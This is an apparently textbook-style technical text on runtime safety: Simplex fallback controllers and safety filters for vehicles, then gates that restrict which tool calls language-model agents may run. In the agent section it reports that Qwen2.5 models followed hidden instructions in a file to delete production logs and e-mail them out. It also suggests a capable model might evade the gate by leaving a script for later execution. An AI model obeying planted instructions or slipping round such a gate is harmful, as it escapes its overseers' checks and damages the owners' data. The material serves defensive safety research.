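The Munich cars search for a new emergency manoeuvre in every planning cycle. A simpler approach is to write one fallback controller in advance, verify it once, and let an unverified controller drive for as long as the fallback could still take over. Engineers need such a fallback because many capable controllers come with no guarantee of their own. For example, model-free reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, without a model of the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's built-in guarantees as "none intrinsic".

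### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the approach in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's *Simplex architecture* as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It has a capable but unverified nominal controller, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

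Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot verify a faster, more complicated one. The fast program can still run inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person sorted the items by hand in place of the fast program.

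Checking a steering command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's monitor instead rejects any command that might take the machine out of the region where the fallback can still stabilise it, and accepts all others, including poor ones.

The argument holds only if faults in the nominal controller cannot corrupt the fallback or the monitor, the fallback always runs on time, and the fallback works correctly despite every fault the designer has allowed for. Sha finds the same principle in the flight controls of the Boeing 777. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models. The article is a research agenda and adds no new evidence that the architecture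 works in those systems.

### Why a recoverable state stays recoverable

Let $\pi_b$ be the fallback controller and $T_B$ the time it has to reach safety. In the notation of the safe-stop invariant, its recoverable set is

$$\mathcal R=\{x:\ \forall w\in W,\ \ \phi(t;x,\pi_b,w)\notin H\ \text{for all }t\in[0,T_B]\ \text{ and }\ \phi(T_B;x,\pi_b,w)\in S\}.$$

The fallback must also keep the system in the safe set $S$ once it is there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a system without disturbances $w$.

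The proof depends on the fact that the system never leaves the fallback's recoverable set while the fallback is in control. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show this in a few lines in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Suppose the fallback can bring the system to safety in ten steps, and it takes the first. The remaining nine steps are harmless and end in the safe set. The fallback keeps the system there, so a tenth step is harmless too. The fallback can therefore also bring the system to safety in ten steps from the new state.

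The rest of the proof is the same induction as for the Munich cars, with recoverable states in place of verified plans. The system starts in a recoverable state. At regular checks, the monitor predicts what will happen if the nominal controller acts until the next check. It accepts the controller's command only if the system would avoid harm during that interval and end it in a recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the system stays in the recoverable set. A verified fallback to a safe state is therefore available at every check, as the safe-stop invariant requires. Between checks, the verified plan is to finish the accepted interval and then fall back. If the nominal controller crashes partway through, another component must keep applying its last command until the interval ends, because the monitor has not checked whether switching earlier is safe.

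The monitor only has to simulate a known controller, whereas the Munich planner has to find a new manoeuvre. But the car can use only the fallback it was given, even when a different manoeuvre would work better.

### An obstacle 32 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 32 metres away, and its nominal controller never slows down. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 10 metres. The monitor runs every half second, during which the car covers 5 metres. The monitor therefore allows the nominal controller to keep driving only if the gap at the next check will be at least 10 metres.

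| Time | Gap now | Gap at the next check without braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 32 m | 27 m | Drive on |
| 0.5 s | 27 m | 22 m | Drive on |
| 1.0 s | 22 m | 17 m | Drive on |
| 1.5 s | 17 m | 12 m | Drive on |
| 2.0 s | 12 m | 7 m | Brake |

The car stops at 4.0 seconds with 2 metres left. It could have braked 0.2 seconds later and still missed the obstacle, but no check is scheduled for that moment. More frequent checks would let the car brake closer to the last safe moment.

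### Three filters built on the same fallback

Kim and colleagues compare three *safety filters*, programs that change the nominal controller's commands only when safety requires it. Two of them use the same validity test. Let $\chi(t)$ be the state after $t$ seconds if the nominal controller acts until a switching time $T_S$ and the fallback acts from then on. Then

$$\mathrm{Valid}(x;T_S)=1\iff \chi(t)\notin H\ \text{for all }t\in[0,T_S+T_B]\ \text{ and }\ \chi(T_S+T_B)\in S .$$

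*Model predictive shielding* tests a single switching time, the next check. The car in the example used this rule.

*Gatekeeper* tests many switching times, from the longest its search horizon allows down to zero, and keeps the latest valid one. At 32 metres, it would find that the car can drive for 2.0 seconds before braking, and the car would start braking at the same place as with model predictive shielding.

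The two filters behave differently when the car could not stop safely after driving a little further but could after driving further still. Suppose the car is 12 metres from a level crossing, no train is due, and stopping anywhere in the first 9 metres past the start of the crossing would leave the car on the tracks. If it drives for half a second and then brakes, it stops 3 metres into the crossing. Model predictive shielding therefore brakes at once, and the car stops 2 metres short. It may then never get across, because half a second of driving from a standstill can't take it to the far side. Gatekeeper finds that the car can drive for 1.5 seconds, brake, and stop 4 metres beyond the crossing, so it lets the car continue.

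But gatekeeper's plan is safe only if the nominal controller behaves as predicted for the whole 1.5 seconds. If the controller slows the car on the tracks, braking will leave it there. The overtaking manoeuvre depends on the controller in the same way once the car passes the point of no return. Kim and colleagues treat the nominal controller as a known function that the filter can simulate. For an opaque controller, this assumption is much harder to justify over several seconds than over a single interval.

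Model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Any state that model predictive shielding accepts passes the validity test with a switch at the next check, and gatekeeper also tests that switching time if its horizon is long enough to include it. Gatekeeper therefore accepts all of these states and may accept more. If gatekeeper's horizon is too short or its list of switching times is too coarse, the two methods behave almost identically.

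A *backup control barrier function* alters the command as little as possible instead of choosing between two controllers. The filter computes $h$, the smallest safety margin that the system would have at any point if the fallback took over now. For the car, with gap $d$ and speed $v$, this is the distance left after full braking, $h=d-v^2/10$. The filter then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

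$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Among the commands that satisfy this limit, the filter picks the one closest to what the nominal controller asked for.

If the designer chooses $\alpha(h)=h$ per second, the limit on the car's acceleration is $a\le 5\,(h/v-1)$. At 10 m/s the filter does nothing until the gap falls to 20 metres, then starts to brake gently. A car still doing 10 m/s at 15 metres would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², and one with no margin left would have to brake at the full 5 m/s². This is more comfortable than sudden full braking, but the filter never runs the fallback. If the nominal controller keeps commanding 10 m/s, the car creeps towards the obstacle ever more slowly without stopping. This meets the safety requirement of a safe stop but not the liveness requirement, so a designer who wants the car to stop needs a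 separate trigger for the fallback.

Kim and colleagues tested the filters in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a robot must travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drives along a clear motorway lane. Its fallback is to move to a distant empty lane, but there is a moving vehicle in between.

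| Scenario | Filter | Time under nominal control | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Corridor | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Corridor | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
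| Motorway | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the corridor, the robot kept retreating to the pocket under the other two filters, whereas gatekeeper let it leave once it could either retreat later or reach the goal. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time there to 1.30 milliseconds. The reported figures are averages over only five runs per scenario. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper. The special-case result is a proof and doesn't depend on the simulations, but the size of gatekeeper's advantage does.

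### The largest possible safe set

All three filters judge a state by what one particular fallback can do from it, so they miss states from which another manoeuvre would work. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system out of harm forever. It starts with a function $l(x)$ that measures the distance from harm and is negative in harmful states. It then works backwards in time. If $f(x,u,w)$ is the state one time step after $x$, under control $u$ and disturbance $w$, each round computes

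$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_u\min_w V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\},\qquad V_0=l .$$

After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will have over the next $k$ steps if the controller makes the best choices and the surroundings make the worst. Once the values stop changing, the states where $V$ is not negative form the largest safe set. For the car that can only brake, that set is $d\ge v^2/10$, the same as the fallback's recoverable set, because no control does better than full braking. If the car could also swerve, the largest safe set would include states closer to the obstacle.

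The usual method stores $V$ at every point of a grid, and each added variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 values per variable, the car's gap and speed need 10,000 points, and a robot with two coordinates and two velocities needs 100 million. The motorway car in the simulations has eight variables, which would require $10^{16}$ points, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Kim and colleagues computed the largest set for a four-variable example so they could compare the filters with it, but they call the method computationally prohibitive in real time for systems with many variables.

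Designers therefore usually settle for an estimate of the recoverable set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the set is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch to the fallback too early. A common estimate is an ellipsoid, which is quick to check but fits irregular regions badly. Jäger and colleagues compute more detailed regions in advance for several fallback controllers and combine the relevant ones while the robot drives. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control updates.

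### Wrong models and missed deadlines

The monitor's predictions depend on the accuracy of its model. On a wet road where the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5, the stopping distance is 16.7 metres. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² starts braking at 12 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s. If the designer assumes 3 m/s², the monitor brakes at 17 metres and the car stops with about 30 centimetres to spare. On a dry road, that monitor always brakes 5 metres earlier than necessary, and the car stops 7 metres short of the obstacle.

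A late decision does similar damage. Suppose the monitor starts its calculation when the car is 12 metres from the obstacle and takes 0.3 seconds to reject the command. By then the gap is 9 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The monitor should calculate each decision one interval ahead, using the predicted state, so that a missed deadline triggers the fallback by default, as it does in the Munich cars. The fallback also needs a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing fallback controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

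### Errors that mislead both controllers

A fallback that brakes perfectly is useless if neither it nor the nominal controller detects the obstacle. In a design called Perception Simplex, the safety layer therefore has its own obstacle detector, which applies a geometric algorithm instead of machine learning to measurements from a laser scanner. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex* that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 metres, the car would be sure to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 40 metres away. If it could brake at 5 m/s² with no delay, it could drive at up to 20 m/s.

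Perception Simplex brakes for any obstacle it finds, even one in the next lane. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use lane markings detected by the car's unverified machine-learning component. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes.

They prove that the safety layer may use such an output if it is independent of the obstacle detector that the layer guards, meaning that neither module depends on the other's output. The guarantee fails if the guarded detector also depends on that output. Suppose a shared program prepares the images and accidentally erases a pedestrian. The machine-learning detector misses her, and the safety layer may too. If the error reaches the safety layer with probability 0.2, and an undetected obstacle leads to a dangerous plan with probability 0.5, the chance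 of harm rises from zero to 10 per cent.

Two modules can meet this definition of independence while reading the same camera, so a dirty lens might mislead both. The analysis excludes this by assuming that every sensor works. It also assumes that the brakes work and that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee still holds if obstacles move away from the car. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the risk can be higher than with Perception Simplex when the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together. For example, a faulty lane detector could place an obstacle in the next lane when the obstacle is directly ahead. Neither design's guarantee covers both detectors failing together.

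### A fallback that needs the broken part

Sha requires that faults cannot corrupt the fallback, which is hard to ensure when both controllers run on the same computer. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) design a fallback that can survive a restart of the whole computing system. Restarting clears many unknown faults. The fallback keeps the machine within a safe region as long as it updates the command to the motors at least once after every restart. The machine must therefore be able to run safely on an old command while the computer is off.

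A car that loses all its electronics needs a fallback that works without them. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024; first presented at a conference in 2020) describes a hydraulic brake that the car's computer keeps adjusting while everything still works. A tank holds fluid under pressure, and a valve determines how hard that pressure will apply the brakes. In the reference design, the computer chooses a new deceleration between 1 and 9 m/s² every quarter of a second and adjusts the valve to match. A watchdog monitors a regular signal from the electronics. If the signal stops, the tank releases its pressure, the valve stays where it was, and the car brakes to a halt. A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its last angle.

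Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres before a junction, with another car close behind. Braking at 9 m/s² risks a rear-end collision, while braking at 2 m/s² takes 100 metres and carries the car into the junction. Braking at 4 m/s² stops it in 50 metres. Because the failure may come at any time in the quarter second before the next update, the computer has to allow for another 5 metres of travel. At this setting, the car still stops within 55 metres, before it reaches the junction.

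The valve also takes up to 0.08 seconds to move. In the worst case, there is a 32 per cent chance that a failure within the interval happens while the valve is between settings, which the planner accounts for. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a prototype into a Volkswagen Golf. The planner minimises the expected risk, which is weaker than proving that the stop is safe, and once the brakes engage, the car can't react to a pedestrian who steps out. But the method depends on very little still working, so it is a reasonable last resort when better fallbacks have failed.

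### Safety filters on learned world models

Some robots plan with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from camera images and other measurements. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a *latent*. If two situations produce the same latent, a filter that reads only the latent must accept both or refuse both, even if one is safe and the other dangerous.

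Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a filter has to refuse for this reason. They grouped similar latents and actions into cells and calculated the proportion of safe actions that shared a cell with a dangerous one, which they call the *overlap*. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 90 to block the dangerous one. The overlap is therefore the smallest proportion of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while blocking every dangerous action in the data.

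They tested this on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block that appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. The fallback was to brake. An action counted as dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They trained three filters, each on the latents of a different network: an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate network trained only on safety labels. They then set each filter's threshold to accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions on average.

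| Source of the latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended when it hit a wall and 11 per cent when it hit the block. With the filter on the separate network, these figures fell to 6 and 1 per cent. The separate network prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, at least in this one maze.

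The ordinary world model's filter shows why an average guarantee can mislead. It accepted only 1.8 per cent of all dangerous actions, within the 2 per cent limit, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block. In pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it always made the same decision for both. Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds using random actions and leave the extension to a planner's own choices for future work. Even where the guarantee applies, a 2 per cent limit lets through up to one dangerous action in 50 on average, so such a filter does not satisfy an invariant that must hold at every moment.

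### Returning to normal operation

In Simplex, the monitor hands control back to the unverified controller once the system has recovered. The switch back doesn't need a separate safety proof if the monitor applies the same test as before, because a command that passes leads to another recoverable state. For example, the car that stopped 2 metres from the obstacle may reverse if it can still stop safely at the end of the next interval.

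Frequent switching causes other problems. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn a filter's intervention on and off many times a second. Jäger and colleagues say this makes control jerky and wears actuators. Switching between several fallback controllers can also destabilise a system that each of them would stabilise alone. One remedy is to make each controller run for a minimum time before the next switch. Another is to allow a switch only if a measure of the system's energy decreases each time.

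Passing the validity test also doesn't show that the nominal controller has been repaired. A controller with a persistent fault could make the car repeatedly brake and recover without ever hitting anything. A Simplex system could therefore require a person's approval after, for example, three interventions in an hour. Factory machines follow a similar rule, in that resetting the emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine.

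Some tasks require a system to leave its safe region for a while. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) consider a drone that can determine its position only in certain areas, with gaps between them. A filter that never let the drone leave an area would trap it in the first one. Their filter lets the drone leave as long as it can return to one of the areas within a fixed time $T$, and switches to a backup controller when the nominal one would return too late. They prove that a system can keep returning to a prescribed set of states on schedule exactly when, from every state in the set, some control brings it back within $T$. The safe-stop invariant permits such excursions only if the drone comes to no harm on the way. The return condition doesn't ensure that, so a drone flying among trees would need a separate constraint to avoid hitting them.

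## Proofs for software agents: restricting which tool calls may run

The Simplex architecture also suits a language model that runs tool calls. The model is the capable but unverified nominal controller, and the gate acts as the monitor by deciding which calls may run. Several quantities from the vehicle proofs have counterparts in software.

| In a vehicle | In a software agent | In the database migration |
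|---|---|---|
| State: position and speed | A list of recorded facts | Record 6,000 copied: yes. Original deleted: no |
| Stopping distance | Effects still in flight | E-mails that the mail server has accepted but not yet delivered |
| Predicted traffic: everywhere another car might be | Every result that a call might return | The deletion succeeds, fails or sends no reply |

Proofs about software agents can't rely on physics. A car's stopping distance follows from its speed and its brakes, and a wet road changes only one number in the formula. No comparable law predicts what a company's refund tool will do, and the company can change the tool overnight.

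Software also has no physical limit on how much can change in one step. Another car can travel only so far in a second, so the predicted set of positions grows gradually and a planner can detect danger as it approaches. But a single command can delete 10,000 records almost as easily as one, so the gate has to check the command before it runs.

Finally, a car's brakes slow the whole car, but an agent's effects may be spread over a mail server, a payment service and other agents it has started. No sensor reads all of these at once, and no single control acts on them all. Proofs about software agents therefore address which tool calls a gate should allow, given the facts on record, instead of predicting motion.

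### Rules that a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out exactly which rules a gate can enforce when nobody can withdraw a call after it has run. In the basic model, an agent proposes one action at a time. The gate has a record of which actions have already taken effect, and it either allows or blocks the new one.

To enforce a rule, the gate must be *sound*, meaning that the effects never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing as long as the agent's proposals comply. If transparency weren't required, a gate that blocked everything would count as enforcing every rule.

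Ray proved that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property, the rule permits at least one course of action, and the gate can determine from the history so far whether a violation has occurred. These conditions are sufficient because a gate that can detect violations can block every action that would cause one and allow the rest.

For the other direction, the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property that Ray's gate cannot enforce while staying transparent. An agent could make a payment and then read files forever without confirming. After each file, a confirmation could still come, so a transparent gate has to let the agent continue. The gate can't block the payment instead, because that would also block an agent that was about to confirm. A program that held the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce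 the rule, but Ray's gate has to decide on each action as it comes.

Many useful rules can be enforced. Ray's examples include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, which needs a counter and a trusted clock, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, which needs one stored fact. However, a rule language can be too powerful to analyse. If it has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything. Ray describes a more limited language that can express both examples and still lets a program always determine this.

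The theorem assumes that the gate's information is correct. A rule against e-mailing personal data to strangers needs a judge that recognises personal data, and in practice that judge is another fallible model. Ray had 23 models judge 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and set each model's threshold so that it would miss at most 5 per cent of violations. Every model then had to block everything, partly because the sample contained only 35 violations.

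The theorem implies that a gate that only blocks calls can't make the system reach a safe state, which the safe-stop invariant requires. The gate can require the next action after a payment to be a confirmation, but the agent may then do nothing, so something else has to carry out the fallback. Ray also treats a blocked call as having no effect, and leaves delays, retries and what the agent learns from the refusal to a separate model. Blocking a call never breaks a safety rule in this sense, but it can leave a job half done.

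### A bound for any model behind the gate

Ray's theorem covers what a gate can enforce but gives no probability of harm when tools behave unpredictably. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) calculates an upper bound on that probability from an agent's logs. The bound holds for any model behind the gate, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

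They reduce the agent's transcript to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as "has permission to write" or "is inside a protected directory". Each combination of answers is one state $s$. The agent chooses from a fixed catalogue of call types $a$, and the gate holds a table $D(s)$ of the calls it permits in each state. One entry, HALT, is always permitted. It hands control to a person and ends the episode. The proof makes four assumptions:

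- The next state depends only on the current state and the call, not on anything earlier in the transcript. This makes the system a *Markov* model.
- Harm is permanent, so a harmful state stays harmful.
- HALT leads to a safe state from every state that is not already harmful.
- A tool responds in the same way whichever model calls it.

Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that call $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the designers knew these probabilities, they could calculate the worst possible risk by working backwards:

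$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the highest probability of harm within the next $k$ calls. It equals 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT, and $V_0$ is 0 in every state that is not harmful. Because the formula takes the maximum over all permitted calls, the result holds whether the model chooses its calls well, makes mistakes or is controlled by an attacker. This is the discrete counterpart of the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation for vehicles, with a probability in place of a safety margin.

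### How much the logs can prove

In practice, the designers have to estimate the probabilities from logs, and the agent's own choices determine what the logs contain. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after one failure, so the number of observations would depend on the results. This undermines the usual statistical bounds, which assume a sample of fixed size. Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by choosing a sample size $n_0$ for each combination of state and call before looking at the data, then using only the first $n_0$ results. If the logs contain fewer than $n_0$, the calculation assumes that anything on a prepared list of possible results could occur with any probability.

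For each combination with enough data, they draw a margin of error around the observed frequencies. With $k$ possible results, $R$ combinations to estimate and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the radius is

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}} .$$

For 1,000 samples, two possible results, 50 combinations and $\delta=0.05$, this gives

$$\beta=\sqrt{0.002\times\ln 2000}\approx 0.123 .$$

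The radius limits the sum of the absolute differences between the true and observed frequencies. Moving probability from a harmless result to a harmful one changes both frequencies by the same amount, so at most half the radius, about 6.2 percentage points, can move this way.

The final calculation repeats the recursion, but in each step it also chooses the most dangerous probabilities within the margin. Writing $C_{s,a}$ for all the distributions that the logs leave possible,

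$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, every agent that makes only permitted calls has risk at most $\bar V_T$ over a task of $T$ calls.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 file writes, none of them harmful, but harm is on the list of possible results. With the numbers above, the calculation must allow for a 6.2 per cent risk per write. If the gate permits ten writes in a row, the bound rises to about 47 per cent. Lowering that ten-write bound to 5 per cent would take about 145,000 samples. Forbidding the call, or showing that harm does not belong on its list of possible results, usually takes less work.

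Baheri and Wei's program fills in the table of permitted calls by starting with every call permitted and removing calls one at a time until the bound falls below a chosen limit. It prioritizes removals that reduce the risk a lot and hinder the task little. The search always ends because a gate that permits only HALT has a calculated risk of zero, although an agent restricted to HALT can't do any work.

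### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one without entering the nine cells in the middle, and each move had a 16 per cent chance of slipping. From 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a gate and calculated that its risk was at most 7.2 per cent. The true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. When they repeated the procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the bound. However, the gate in the first test forbade half of the available moves.

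The second test used a simulated file system, where the agent's task was to change a file in a production directory after getting confirmation. The agent could do harm by giving itself write access to that directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a competent scripted agent that never did either of these things.

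A simpler gate treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, so it found no risk and blocked nothing. An adversarial agent then did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's gate treated calls that did not appear in the logs as unknown rather than impossible. It blocked 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversarial agent did no harm.

The calculated risk here was 0.00, but counting alone could not establish that figure from 4,000 episodes. Most of the assurance must come from the prepared lists of possible results, so the guarantee fails if an engineer leaves a possible result off a list.

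They then put seven controllers behind the same gate: the scripted agent, and three sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5, each with two settings for randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with hidden instructions to delete the production logs and e-mail them out. The gate had different effects on the three models that ran without randomness.

| Model | Harmful episodes without gate | Harmful episodes with gate | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
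|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model followed the hidden instructions in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes, and the gate blocked every deletion it attempted. The mid-sized model repeatedly requested write access too early. When the gate rejected the request and prompted the model again, it often went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never finished a task.

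No harm occurred in any of the 1,050 episodes with the gate. At 95 per cent confidence, the average rate of harm is therefore below 0.29 per cent, and the rate for any one controller is below 2 per cent. But the models are small and the file system is a toy. The theorem holds for any model, so testing a stronger one would mainly check the assumptions. A capable model might, for instance, leave a script in a permitted directory for another program to run in production later, and the recorded facts would not show this.

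The choice of facts is the weakest point, because engineers make it by hand. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in 4 of the 7 combinations it could check. They point out that such a test can reveal an inadequate list of facts but can't prove that a list is adequate. If earlier history can still shift the probabilities by up to $\eta$, the bound for a task of $T$ calls rises by as much as $T\eta/2$. With ten calls and $\eta=0.02$, that adds up to 10 percentage points.

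### When HALT is not safe

The assumption that halting carries no risk fails in the database migration, though it seems harmless in the file system, where the task is a single authorised change. If the agent halts halfway through record 6,000, the website can't find thousands of customers, yet the recursion gives this outcome a risk of zero. The gate can also cause such a halt. In the tests with language models, it halted the agent after a fourth refusal in a row.

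One way to correct the recursion is to give halting its own risk $h(s)$:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a\in D(s),\,a\neq \mathrm{HALT}}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')\Big\}.$$

In the migration as first described, $h(s)$ is close to 1 from soon after the first deletion until the website switches to the finished new database. A gate with any reasonable risk limit would therefore prevent the agent from starting. Preventing it is correct for that design, but the company still needs to move its data.

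The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. Replace HALT with a recovery program, outside the agent, that either finishes the current step or undoes it. The gate then lets the agent begin a step only if someone has checked that the program can finish or undo it. Let $K(s,a)$ be the set of states that call $a$ might lead to, and let $\mathcal R$ be the recovery program's recoverable set. The gate permits $a$ in state $s$ only if

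$$K(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal R .$$

Suppose the company also changes the website so that it searches both databases during the migration. It is then safe to stop whenever each record is intact in exactly one database. For a single record, the recovery program has these options:

| Situation | Finish the step | Undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| Record only in the old database | Nothing to finish | Nothing to undo |
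| Copied but not yet compared with the original | Unsafe, as the copy may be garbled | Delete the copy |
| Copied and compared, original still present | Delete the original | Delete the copy |
| Original deleted, e-mail not sent | Send the e-mail | Copy the record back |
| E-mail sent | Nothing to finish | Not possible, as the customer has the new link |

The gate lets the agent copy a record because the program can delete the copy. It blocks deletion of the original until a comparison shows that the copy is correct, and it blocks the e-mail until the original has been deleted. An agent that garbles addresses would therefore get no further than making a bad copy, which the program can remove.

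If a copy request gets no reply, it may still be on its way. The recovery program may then find nothing to delete, and the copy may arrive a moment later. If the new database rejects requests more than 30 seconds old, the program can wait 30 seconds and then delete whatever has arrived. This wait adds 30 seconds to the time needed to stop safely.

By the same induction as for Simplex, recovery is then always available. In practice, the recovery program can fail. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts from some state that the agent can reach, the overall bound can't be below 0.1 per cent. The program's failure rate has to be measured, including by testing cancel functions and undo methods.

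### Verified plans

A gate that checks one call at a time may allow a series of individually harmless calls that leaves the agent with no good way to continue. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks a complete plan before the agent makes any calls. The language model writes the plan as a small program with branches. An automatic verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the company's policy.

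In one of their examples, a plan to cancel an airline booking looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown. A correct plan ends either with the booking cancelled or in a *halting* state, where the agent can't safely proceed and the booking is unchanged. This is much closer to a safe stop than an unconditional HALT, because the verifier checks the state in which the plan ends.

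A language model may still depart from its plan, so a separate monitor checks each call during execution. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan and can choose another branch. Soteria also handles some of the liveness rules that a gate can't enforce. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier checks that every successful path includes that step.

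He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared it with several other systems, including AgentSpec, a language for writing safety rules that pair a trigger and a condition with a response. For example, such a rule could require a person's approval for any refund above 500 dollars. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test:

| Tasks | System | Completed without violations | Total violations |
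|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | No safeguards | 52.0% | 11 |
| Airline service | AgentSpec | 56.0% | 7 |
| Airline service | Soteria | 88.0% | 0 |
| Retail service | No safeguards | 46.5% | 17 |
| Retail service | AgentSpec | 37.7% | 13 |
| Retail service | Soteria | 90.4% | 0 |
| Files and documents | No safeguards | 11.6% | 34 |
| Files and documents | AgentSpec | 9.3% | 30 |
| Files and documents | Soteria | 18.6% | 0 |

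The zero violation counts show that Soteria's monitor works, but not that its rules capture everything the company wanted. The monitor blocks whatever its formal rules forbid, and He and colleagues count violations against the same kind of rules, some of which they corrected or added while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence that having a plan to return to helps.

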